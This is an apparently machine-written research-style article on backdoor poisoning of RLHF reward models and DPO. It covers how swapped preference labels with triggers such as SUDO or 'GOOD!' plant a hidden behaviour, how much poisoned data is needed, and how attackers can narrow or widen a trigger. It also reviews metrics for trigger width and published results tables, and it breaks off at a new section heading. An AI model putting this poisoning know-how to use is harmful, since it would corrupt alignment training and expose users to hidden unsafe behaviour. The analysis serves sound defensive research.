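# What a Poisoned Reward Model Learns: Trigger Generalization and False Activation

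## How poisoned comparisons put a trigger into a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and it learns to give that answer the higher score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It made the first version of ChatGPT possible and remains one of several stages in training current chat models.

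Anyone who can tamper with the human judgements used to train a reward model can also influence what the language model learns. In a backdoor attack, someone corrupts a small share of these judgements so that the reward model behaves normally on most text but favours bad answers whenever a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a nonsense word, a stock phrase, a topic or a tone. Researchers have studied whether such attacks work far more than how closely new text must resemble the trigger to cause the bad behaviour.

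### Preference pairs and the pairwise loss

Each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better than the other. To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer on top. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this layer takes the network's internal state at the end of the text and turns it into a single number, the score r. The text includes the prompt p and the answer, so r can depend on either one, or on how they fit together.

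Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log sigmoid(r(p, better) − r(p, worse)).

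The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Suppose a prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and an annotator prefers an answer that refuses to one that gives instructions. If the reward model scores the refusal 2.0 and the instructions 1.0, the margin is 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1, the probability drops to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. A negative margin means that the model prefers the answer the annotator rejected. Training corrects each pair in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking, so the correction is almost three times as strong when the scores are swapped.

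The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 7.0 and 6.0 produce the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. This matters for where an attacker puts the trigger.

### The poisoned pair

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, set out the recipe that several later experiments copy. Their attacker is one of the paid annotators. This person writes a harmful prompt, ends it with a secret word, and labels the more harmful of the two answers as the better one. Researchers simulate this by taking a public set of preference pairs, adding the signal to some of the prompts and swapping the labels. The attacker hopes for a reward model in which

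r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful), but r(p + trigger, harmless) < r(p + trigger, harmful).

Training tends to produce this because the trigger lets the network fit both the ordinary and the poisoned labels, which lowers the loss. When an attacker adds the secret word to the email prompt and swaps the labels, a reward model that ignores the word still scores the refusal 2.0 and the instructions 1.0, so its loss on this pair is 1.31. If the model instead swaps the two scores whenever the word is present, the loss on the poisoned pair falls to 0.31 and the loss on ordinary pairs doesn't change.

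Swapped labels without a trigger contradict the honest ones, and the reward model has no trigger it can use to reconcile them. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared poisoning with and without a trigger on chat models trained from preferences. Randomly chosen pairs with a trigger did more damage than selected pairs with swapped labels alone. Without a trigger, the researchers had to corrupt a quarter of the data, even when they selected the pairs, to match the effect of corrupting half of it at random.

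An attacker who uses a trigger needs to alter far fewer training pairs. The share of pairs altered is called the poisoning rate. The harmlessness data that both teams used holds 42,537 pairs, so a rate of 0.5% is about 212 pairs. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments with the trigger word SUDO, that rate was enough to push reward models' accuracy below chance on prompts containing the word.

### A trigger in the prompt or in the answer

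*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a harmless example of a trigger in the prompt. The question is which US state produces the most peaches, and the two answers are California, which is correct, and Georgia. Adding SUDO after the question makes a poisoned reward model score Georgia higher, even though neither answer has changed.

The attacker can also put the trigger in the answer. In an experiment from *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), researchers altered 1% of the training pairs by adding "GOOD!" to the start of an answer and labelling that answer as preferred. Answers with the word then won about 86% of the comparisons they should have lost, averaged over four datasets. This held for both a small GPT-2 model and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by at most about two points.

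The network has to learn something different for each of these two placements. A trigger in the answer can work as a fixed bonus. If "GOOD!" adds three points, the email instructions go from 1.0 to 4.0 and outscore the refusal at 2.0, whatever else the text contains. A fixed bonus for a word in the prompt doesn't change the ranking, because both answers share the prompt and the extra points cancel in the subtraction. To reverse the ranking, the network has to combine the trigger with features of the answers, so that qualities that normally raise a score now lower it. This follows from the loss alone. Findings about answer triggers may therefore not carry over to prompt triggers, since a network could learn the bonus from a cruder feature of the text than the reversal requires.

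Answer triggers are harder to study because reward models sometimes respond to flattering or alarming phrases that no attacker planted. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also gives a case where adding a warning to the better answer and an assurance of safety to the worse one reversed the ranking. "GOOD!" is itself praise, so some of its effect may not come from poisoning. To measure how much of it does, an experimenter needs a clean model trained in the same way on unaltered data.

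### From the scores to the language model

The language model that developers train against the reward model is the policy. The usual method at this stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs in a loop. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

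maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this goal has a simple form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β). Take β = 1 and suppose the reference model finds the refusal and the email instructions equally likely. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 then lead to a policy that, choosing between these two answers, declines 73% of the time. Let the trigger exchange the scores and the same policy gives instructions 73% of the time.

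Much of a trigger's effect is lost between the reward model and the policy, although in theory it would pass intact. The attacker cannot label the answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning, and the policy is exposed to the trigger only if it occurs in the prompts used there. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the reward model's training prompts at this stage, yet they still needed a poisoning rate of about 5% before the final chat model misbehaved, ten times the rate that was enough for the reward model. A policy may therefore behave normally on a near copy of the trigger even if its reward model responds to that copy.

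Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around. If the reward determines the policy, then the policy reveals the reward: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r equals β log(policy probability / reference probability). The prompt term cancels in the margin, as any prompt-only term must. Substituting the rest into the pairwise loss gives

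−log sigmoid(β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)]),

with π for the policy's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. Developers can minimize this directly on preference pairs, with no scoring and no loop. The method is cheaper and steadier than PPO, and several teams have used it to study poisoned preferences. Their results concern a policy with a reward function implicit in its probabilities, which is a different object from a reward model with a scoring layer.

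In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The implicit kind relied more on the particular words in the answers. It was less accurate than the explicit kind when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, though it did as well or better on mathematics and code. Their analysis suggests that raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a differently worded equivalent unchanged, or even lower it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently does worse than an explicit one, in models of two to seven billion parameters. If the same is true of triggers, a DPO model should learn a narrower trigger than an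 explicit reward model trained on the same poisoned pairs. This is a conjecture, because Razin and colleagues changed the wording of answers but planted no triggers.

DPO and reward-model training can also differ because of the reference model DPO starts from. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two optimise the same objective only if the reference model does not favour the answer labelled worse too strongly. Poisoned pairs are likely to break this condition, because a model already tuned for safety gives the harmful answer a very low probability. Suppose the reference model favours a refusal over harmful instructions by 20 to 1, and the poisoned label marks the instructions as better. With β = 1, DPO can cut its loss from 0.69 to 0.22 by reducing the ratio to 5 to 1, even though the model still favours the refusal.

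A model may learn a preference through DPO without showing it in its output, because an answer can rank above its paired alternative and still be unlikely compared with everything else the model could write. In a test from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs taught a negative stance towards AI whenever that subject came up. Measurements indicated that the models had learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but on new prompts the negative stance appeared 30% of the time for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model.

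Poisoning rates are also hard to compare across methods. Pathmanathan and colleagues report success against DPO with 0.5% of the data poisoned, where earlier work with PPO had needed 4% or more, but much of that gap comes from how they picked the pairs. After a Llama 2 model had made five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated its harmfulness 3.42 out of 5 when 0.5% of pairs were poisoned and selected for their influence on DPO, and 3.43 when 4% were poisoned and picked at random. In the PPO experiments, choosing the pairs with the widest reward gap had not reduced the amount of poisoned data needed.

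### What the model might have learned

If the attack works, putting the secret word SUDO at the end of a prompt reverses the reward model's ranking. On the narrowest account, the model has learned that exact string, and only SUDO in capitals triggers the reversal.

On a looser account, fragments and near copies of the trigger might also work, such as lower-case "sudo", a misspelling, or two words from a five-word phrase.

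At its broadest, the learned trigger may be a rule, tone or topic that the poisoned pairs share. The model may have learned to reverse its ranking after any odd capitalized word at the end of a request. If the attacker used many angry sentences as triggers, anger alone may be enough. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately aim for this kind of generalization in *GREAT*. They argue that attacks built on a rare token or a few fixed phrases need a close match to work reliably. They use DPO to design an attack that violent requests in angry language should trigger, whatever the wording, including sentences absent from the training data.

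The boundary between these accounts need not be sharp, because a reward model's scores are continuous. The margin might be −1 with the exact trigger, −0.2 with a misspelling and 0.8 with an unrelated word. Even the −0.2 margin would affect a policy trained on this reward model. With β = 1 and two answers equally likely at the start, it would move the odds to 55 to 45 in favour of the bad answer.

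A narrow trigger keeps an attacker's backdoor private and hard to find by chance, while a wide one also affects people who have never heard of it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can find the backdoor with rough guesses only if the trigger is wide enough for them to set it off. A wider trigger also makes ordinary users more likely to get a bad answer by accident, through a phrase or mood that resembles what the attacker planted.

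## Why the poisoned data does not settle what the trigger is

A reward model might read a trigger phrase as five tokens, the short pieces into which language models divide text. The attacker adds the whole phrase to the prompt of every poisoned pair. A prompt could contain any of 32 combinations of these tokens, but the training data cover only two. Clean pairs contain none of the tokens and have honest labels, while poisoned pairs contain all five and have swapped labels. Even if the model could only keep or reverse its ranking for each of the other 30 combinations, more than a billion rules (2^30) would fit every training pair.

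The poisoned data fits several rules, including "reverse when all five tokens are present", "reverse when the first token is present", and "reverse when at least two tokens are present". These rules give the same margins on the training pairs, so they have the same pairwise loss.

In Rando and Tramèr's recipe, the poisoned pairs also share more than the secret word. The word always ends the prompt, and the prompt always asks for something harmful. A rule that requires both conditions fits the data as well as a rule that applies wherever the word appears, in any prompt.

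Honest data do eliminate some of the rules a model could learn. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, poisoned a film-review classifier with a sentence about seeing a film with friends at the cinema. Many honest reviews contain the word "friends", so a model that reacted to that word alone would misjudge them, and training would correct it. Longer fragments of the sentence are rarer, so honest data may contain too few of them to have the same effect. A string like SUDO hardly appears in honest data at all.

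*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides definitions that make this point more formal. It defines a feature as any yes-or-no function of the input, and a feature's support as the set of training examples for which the answer is yes. "Contains all five tokens" and "contains the first token" are different features with identical support. Khaddaj and colleagues wanted to tell triggers apart from natural features. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in an image dataset, and adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". They argue that nothing distinguishes such a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about what natural data look like. The same reasoning applies to a trigger and its parts.

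A held-out test from the same source as the training data does not help identify the trigger, because its examples also contain either the whole trigger or none of it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that when many predictors do equally well on such a test, a training procedure that selects only for performance on that test returns an arbitrary one of them.

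Even without poisoning, reward models trained on the same data can have similar held-out accuracy and prefer different answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On the two tasks with human preference data, the standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out pairs was less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. None of these models contained a trigger, but the results make it plausible that two reward models trained on the same poisoned pairs could reverse their preferences equally often on the full trigger and respond differently to half of it.

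### What a trigger in the prompt has to change

Since a fixed bonus for a word in the prompt cannot reverse a ranking, the model has to learn something else. When the attacker adds a trigger t to a prompt p, the score of an answer y can change in two ways:

r(p + t, y) = r(p, y) + C + D(y).

C is the same for every answer to that prompt, while D depends on the answer. Writing m for the margin gives

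m(p + t) = m(p) + D(better) − D(worse).

The fixed bonus C has dropped out. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves the matching result for training, that under any loss that depends only on score differences, the gradients on the scores of all the answers to a prompt add up to zero. Training therefore never directly raises or lowers those scores together. C may still drift as a side effect, because all prompts share the network's weights.

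To fit the poisoned labels, the network needs a D, the change the trigger makes to an answer's reward, that differs between answers. In a simple version, D(y) = −4h(y), where h is 1 for a refusal and 0 for harmful instructions. The trigger then lowers the reward of the refusal to the email prompt from 2.0 to −2.0 and leaves the instructions at 1.0, so the refusal's margin goes from 1 to −3. The margin between two soup recipes doesn't change, because both have the same h. A fragment of the trigger in a prompt can therefore change the margin only when the two answers differ in the quality that the network has tied to the trigger.

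A bonus for a trigger in the answer, by contrast, remains after the subtraction if only one of the two answers contains the trigger.

False activation, in which the poisoned behaviour appears on harmless text that resembles the trigger, therefore takes two forms. With a prompt trigger, the reward model reverses its ranking of the answers when a user's request contains a fragment of the trigger. With an answer trigger, an answer that happens to contain a fragment scores too high, even if the request is ordinary. Training the policy on these inflated scores could then make the fragment more common in its answers to all kinds of prompts.

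Because C can take any value, a single raw score provides no information about a prompt trigger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says more generally that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, not by treating its raw score as an absolute measure. Rafailov and colleagues prove that C does not change the ideal policy either, but it is less harmless in practice, and *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) treats such prompt-level shifts as a source of instability in PPO.

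C also matters when developers compare answers to different prompts, for example to keep the highest-scoring answers in a large pool as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt intact but replaced 23% to 50% of the answers that six reward models selected from one pool. A trigger that only moved C would pass every pairwise test and could still push a prompt's answers into or out of such a selection. Poisoned labels don't teach the model to move C, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

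### A five-token example

Suppose the full five-token trigger shifts the margin by −4 and each token contributes an equal −0.8. A pair with a clean margin of 1.5 keeps its ranking with one token, at a margin of 0.7, and flips with two, at −0.1. A pair with a clean margin of 0.5 flips with one token, at −0.3. In general, a pair flips once the number of tokens exceeds its clean margin divided by 0.8, so the pairs with the smallest clean margins flip with the fewest tokens.

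Fragments of the trigger can make the policy worse even when they don't reverse the reward model's preference between two answers. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, a reward margin of 1.5 leads to a policy that gives the worse answer 18% of the time. One stray trigger token raises that to 33%.

The equal split is only one of the rules that fit the poisoned data. The table shows the results for the pair with a clean margin of 1.5 under two other rules that fit.

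| Tokens in the prompt | Equal split | First token carries the whole shift | Shift only if all five are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First only | 0.7 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| First two | −0.1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Last four | −1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All five | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The training data contain only the top and bottom rows, where the columns agree. On a poisoned pair with these scores, the loss is 0.08 under each rule.

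The assumption that the five trigger tokens contribute equally to the shift holds for a linear model whose weights start at zero. The shift is then a sum of five weights, one per token. (For a prompt trigger, each weight multiplies the difference in h between the answers, since a plain bonus would cancel.) Because the tokens always appear together, every training pair changes all five weights by the same amount. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and any initial differences remain at the end of training.

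Developers often add a penalty on large weights, and the kind of penalty affects whether the model spreads weight across several features. Five weights of −0.8 have a sum of squares of 3.2, while a single weight of −4 has 16, so a penalty on squared weights favours the even split. The absolute values sum to 4 in both cases, so a penalty on them favours neither. Lecture slides by the statistician Patrick Breheny show that with two identical predictors, the absolute penalty allows infinitely many solutions, and adding a squared penalty leaves only one, with equal weights. Zou and Hastie (2005) named this the grouping effect in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*.

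A small change to the network breaks the symmetry. Suppose each token's weight is minus the square of a learned number u. Training then changes each u in proportion to its current value, which preserves the ratios between the u's instead of the differences. Two tokens that start with u at 0.03 and 0.01 end up with weights in the ratio 9 to 1, so a shift of −4 splits into −3.6 and −0.4. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) describes how the starting scale of such networks affects where they end up between solutions with small squared weights and solutions with small absolute weights, which tend to use fewer features. A reward model has many layers and starts from a pretrained language model that already handles rare strings and common words differently, so there is little reason to expect it to divide the shift equally between tokens.

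A network can also be sensitive to changes in one property of a trigger but not in another. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, poisoned image classifiers with a small grey patch in one corner. When they moved the patch by two or three pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the patch also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening it made no difference. All the poisoned training images had the patch at the same place and brightness, so the data does not explain why brightening had no effect when moving or darkening the patch did.

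### Counterexamples and varied triggers

An attacker who wants a narrow trigger can add the missing rows of the table to the training data as counterexamples, which are pairs that contain a fragment of the trigger and carry the correct label. Under the equal split, adding four of the five tokens to the pair with a clean margin of 1.5 lowers its margin to −1.7 and raises its loss from 0.20 to 1.87, so training moves the model strongly away from the equal split.

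Smaller weights can't solve the problem. If five equally weighted tokens together shift the margin by −s, any four of them shift it by −0.8s. The full trigger flips a pair and four tokens do not only if the clean margin is between 0.8s and s. If s is 4, that range is 3.2 to 4. The margins of real pairs vary far more widely than that, so the network can fit both the poisoned pairs and the counterexamples only by learning a response to the combination of all five tokens.

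Yang and colleagues based an attack on this principle. For a trigger of three words, they inserted every two-word combination of those words into honest examples without changing the labels, which made false activation much rarer in their text classifiers. They say the counterexamples must include both the attacker's target label and the other labels, because otherwise the fragment becomes the trigger of a new backdoor. For a trigger in the answers of preference pairs, the equivalent is to put the fragment in the preferred answer as often as in the rejected one. Putting it in both answers of a pair teaches the model nothing about the bonus, because the bonus cancels. For a prompt trigger, the counterexamples need prompts whose answers differ in h, which in Rando and Tramèr's setting means harmful requests with the refusal marked as better.

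The model learns a narrower trigger when the counterexamples are closer to the true one. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) hid a random 20% of an image trigger and kept the correct labels on half of the images they altered. On one standard dataset, their measure of how exactly the trigger must match rose from 0% to about 85%, and the full trigger still worked almost every time. The gain shrank as they hid more of the trigger, because an image with a mostly hidden trigger differs little from a clean one.

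Counterexamples only constrain a model's behaviour on similar inputs, so four-token fragments of the trigger do not determine how the model responds to a paraphrase of it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that backdoor training unavoidably creates triggers other than the intended one. A network compresses a large space of inputs into a smaller space of internal features, and the trigger moves those features in a certain direction. Any other input that moves them the same way should set off the same behaviour. In an image classifier, they moved the features of clean images along this direction. At 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves them, the probability of the attacker's class had risen from about 7% to about 90%.

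The proof assumes that the trigger survives most small random changes to the input, which is a more natural assumption for pixels than for words. Finding the alternative triggers also required a separate optimization for each image. When the search allowed any misclassification, the attacker's class was among the least common results, so the backdoor was not close to most inputs. Other triggers may therefore exist even if ordinary inputs never contain them.

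An attacker can widen a trigger by varying it. Suppose there are 200 poisoned pairs, each with a different angry sentence, and a linear model has one weight for anger and one for each sentence, all starting from zero. All 200 pairs update the anger weight, while each sentence weight is updated by only one pair, so the anger weight ends up 200 times as large. If the total shift is −4, about −3.98 comes from anger and −0.02 from the particular sentence, so an angry sentence that was not in the poisoned data still gets almost the full shift.

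If all 200 pairs had used the same angry sentence, the same pairs would have supported both weights equally, and each would have ended at −2. So even a fixed phrase can leave a model partly sensitive to tone, unless the honest data contain enough angry prompts with correct labels. Li and colleagues deliberately varied their poisoned images by randomly flipping and resizing them during training, which produced an attack that withstood those changes. Dutta and colleagues support their angry-language trigger in *GREAT* with influence functions, which estimate how much a training example changes a model's behaviour on another input.

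### Measuring how wide a trigger is

Researchers have developed four measures relevant to this question, all for classifiers. Each needs some adjustment before it can be used on a reward model.

**Attack success rate.** In the form that Li and colleagues use, this is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once they carry the trigger. For a reward model, the natural equivalent is

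ASR = share of pairs with m(p) > 0 for which m(p + t) < 0.

The condition m(p) > 0 matters because reward models make many mistakes without any trigger. The smaller models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained agreed with only 66% to 71% of held-out human preferences. Some researchers instead report triggered accuracy, the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly when the trigger is present. With those models, a harmless word would leave triggered accuracy at around 70%, and a reader could mistake the remaining 30% for an effect of the word. However, the attack success rate does not distinguish a margin of −0.1 from one of −5, and it does not measure width when computed only for the exact trigger.

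**False triggered rate.** Yang and colleagues apply the same calculation to a fragment S in place of the trigger T, then average over fragments:

FTR(S) = ASR with S in place of T; FTR(T) = average of FTR(S) over fragments S of T.

In practice they average over five plausible fragments, inserting each one into every suitable test input. Few natural inputs contain any given fragment, and using only those that do would mean testing different fragments on different inputs. For a reward model, they insert the fragment into the prompt when testing a prompt trigger and into only the worse answer when testing an answer trigger.

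The false triggered rate depends on the test pairs as well as the trigger. Under the equal split, a two-token fragment has a rate of 100% if every pair has a clean margin of 1.5 and 0% if every pair has a margin of 3. A reward-model study should therefore report the average change in margin next to the rate. Averaging over fragments can also hide cases where a single word causes all the false activations. And the rate doesn't measure how often people write the fragment, which determines how many users it affects.

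**Attack success rate difference.** Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, compare a poisoned model with a clean one on the same triggered test set:

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|.

In one experiment, a poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label to 93% of film-review sentences rewritten as poetry, but a clean classifier gave it to 79%, so poisoning accounted for only 14 points. When the trigger was an inserted word, the figures were 100% and 9%. Some of the rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had changed meaning so that the attacker's label was correct. A clean reward model might likewise respond to a tone or topic trigger, or to a word of praise like "GOOD!".

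The absolute value hides the direction of the difference, so a fragment that disturbs the poisoned model less than the clean one looks like an attack. For margins, a signed version is more informative:

[m_poisoned(p + S) − m_poisoned(p)] − [m_clean(p + S) − m_clean(p)].

If a fragment lowers the margin by 0.8 in the poisoned model and by 0.3 in the clean one, poisoning accounts for 0.5 of the drop. C cancels within each margin, but the scale of the margins still needs correcting, since one model may spread its scores twice as widely as another. Dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation on ordinary pairs would do this. Both the clean and the poisoned model also need several training runs, because one run of each can differ through random seeds alone.

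**Backdoor exclusivity.** Qiu and colleagues measure how far they can alter a trigger before it stops working:

Excl = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min)√N).

δ_max is the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor, δ_b is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows, t_min and t_max are the lowest and highest pixel values, and N is the number of pixels. The score is an average over 100 poisoned inputs. A score near 0% means that a trigger almost as different from the original as possible still works, and a score near 100% means that only triggers very close to the original do.

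The exponent makes the percentages hard to interpret. For their patch trigger, counterexamples raised exclusivity from 0% to about 85%, although the size of the largest working change fell only from 7.76 to 6.68. The measure also depends on how well the search works. For the ordinary attack, a simpler search found a largest change of 5.13 instead of 7.76, which would have made the backdoor look narrower than it was. A low score means that at least one very different trigger works, not that most do. Li and colleagues' patch stopped working reliably when they just dimmed it.

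Text has no pixel range, so a version for reward models would have to count edits. One option is

Excl = 1 − (largest number of trigger tokens one can delete with the margin still negative) / (number of tokens in the trigger).

Under the equal split, the pair with a clean margin of 1.5 needs two of the five tokens to flip, so it still flips after three deletions and scores 40%. The pair with a margin of 0.5 can lose four tokens and scores 20%, while a pair with a margin of 3 can lose only one and scores 80%. As with the false triggered rate, the average depends on the pairs in the test set. Deletions test only fragments of the trigger, so a test of tone or topic would have to replace the trigger with new sentences that share that quality.

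## Tests on reward models with and without the exact trigger

Researchers have scored poisoned reward models directly in three studies, first on ordinary test pairs and then on the same pairs with the planted trigger added. These two conditions correspond to the top and bottom rows of the five-token table. The trigger worked in all three studies. The results also give some detail about how a reward model reverses its ranking, which affects how we should expect it to treat a fragment of the trigger.

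### LLaMA-2 reward models poisoned with SUDO

Rando and Tramèr built their reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's open family of language models. They first fine-tuned each model on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then trained the reward model on the harmlessness pairs alone, after poisoning a random share of them with SUDO. The fine-tuning data also contained the poisoned examples, so SUDO appeared in both stages, but Rando and Tramèr say the attack also works when the fine-tuning data are clean.

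Each model then ranked about 2,200 held-out pairs, once with SUDO at the end of every prompt and once without it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
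| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

For the clean models (the row without poisoning), adding SUDO to the prompts changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the word has almost no effect on a reward model that wasn't trained on poisoned data. Without the word, the poisoned models' accuracy stayed within two points of the clean models' at every poisoning rate, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the attack.

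Model size made no consistent difference. The 13B model's apparent recovery between 3% and 4% poisoning is probably noise, since each cell comes from one trained model and sampling error with 2,200 pairs is about a point. The 7B model's lag at 3% is too large for sampling error to explain, but it might disappear with another random seed.

Accuracy on triggered pairs levels off a little above a quarter because the models make mistakes even without a trigger. A reward model that ranks 74.1% of pairs correctly would get 25.9% correct if it reversed every ranking. The 7B model at 10% poisoning reached 27.2%, so more poisoning could have lowered its accuracy only slightly.

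Triggered accuracy gives only a rough idea of the attack success rate. At 0.5% poisoning, accuracy fell by 32 points. This means the trigger flipped 43% of the correctly ranked pairs if it left every wrongly ranked pair unchanged, or 77% if it also corrected every wrongly ranked pair. Rando and Tramèr did not publish the attack success rate, but later researchers measured it for one of their models.

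Choosing which pairs to poison helped surprisingly little. In one variant, Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to find the pairs with the widest reward gap between the harmless and harmful answers, and poisoned those. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, this lowered triggered accuracy less than random selection did (49.1% against 42.5%). At 3% it lowered accuracy more (29.0% against 38.2%), and at 10% the two methods did equally well. Poisoning prompts on only one topic also gave similar results overall.

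### What the trigger does to the margin

Accuracy shows which answer scores higher but not by how much. Rando and Tramèr therefore also plotted each test pair's margin, with the margin without SUDO in the prompt on the horizontal axis and the margin with SUDO on the vertical axis. For a clean model, the points lie along a rising line because the word doesn't change the margins. As the poisoning rate increases, the points tilt the other way. The pairs with the largest margins for the harmless answer without SUDO become those with the largest margins for the harmful answer when SUDO is added.

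The falling slope means that the trigger takes more away from pairs with larger margins. This rules out the assumption in the five-token example that the full trigger lowers every margin by the same 4 points, which would move the whole cloud down but keep its upward slope. In the earlier formula, D(y), the change that the trigger makes to an answer's score, must roughly fall as the score the answer would otherwise get rises. In the limiting case, D(y) = −2r(p, y), and the trigger turns every margin m into −m.

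The difference between the fixed shift and full reversal matters when only a fragment of the trigger is present. Suppose a fragment produces a proportional part of the full effect. A fragment with 40% of the effect then lowers every margin by 1.6 under the fixed shift, but multiplies every margin by 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 under full reversal. The table compares the two for three pairs.

| Clean margin | Fixed shift, 40% of the effect | Reversal, 40% of the effect | Fixed shift, 60% of the effect | Reversal, 60% of the effect |
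|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

With a fixed shift, stronger fragments flip more pairs, starting with those that have the smallest margins. With reversal, no pair flips until the fragment carries half of the trigger's effect, when they all flip. A fragment with 40% of the effect would therefore have a false triggered rate of zero, even though it shrinks every margin by four-fifths. A policy trained on those scores would still give the worse answer more often. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, shrinking a margin from 1.5 to 0.3 raises the worse answer's share from 18% to 43%.

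Real models will fall somewhere between these two cases, but the plot doesn't show exactly where because Rando and Tramèr normalized both axes. It shows the slope's direction but not its size in units of reward. The slope is also weaker at low poisoning rates, so the trigger reverses some pairs and barely affects others.

### Six other strings

SUDO might have been an unusually effective trigger, so Rando and Tramèr trained more 7B reward models with six other triggers: a dollar sign, "chuela2502", a jumble of digits, brackets and punctuation, "BeHarmfulNow", a row of five question marks, and "SuperGodModeActivated". As the poisoning rate rose, accuracy with and without the trigger changed in much the same way for all of them.

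Rando and Tramèr write that the attack generalizes to any trigger, meaning that an attacker can plant almost any string. They tested each model only with the string they had planted in it, so the result does not show that a model poisoned with one string reacts to another.

There are seven triggers, including SUDO, and a set of models poisoned with each. The published results cover each trigger on its own models but do not cover the other 42 pairings of triggers and models, some of which would have been informative. The jumble contains dollar signs and a question mark, so adding a lone "$" to the prompts of the model poisoned with the jumble would test whether a fragment of the trigger has an effect. "BeHarmfulNow" and "SuperGodModeActivated" are both invented commands in run-together capitalized words. If a model poisoned with one of them also reversed its ranking for the other, it would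 have learned something about their form or meaning.

The row of question marks provides a little evidence about the trigger's width. Many prompts in the harmlessness data end in a single question mark, and nearly all of their pairs keep their honest labels. These pairs act as natural counterexamples, as reviews containing "friends" did for the film classifier. The model's accuracy on ordinary prompts did not drop sharply, as it would have if one question mark had been enough to set it off, so at least this model separated five question marks from one. It may still respond to three or four, or to a row of exclamation marks, because few honest prompts end that way.

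### Triggers placed in the answers

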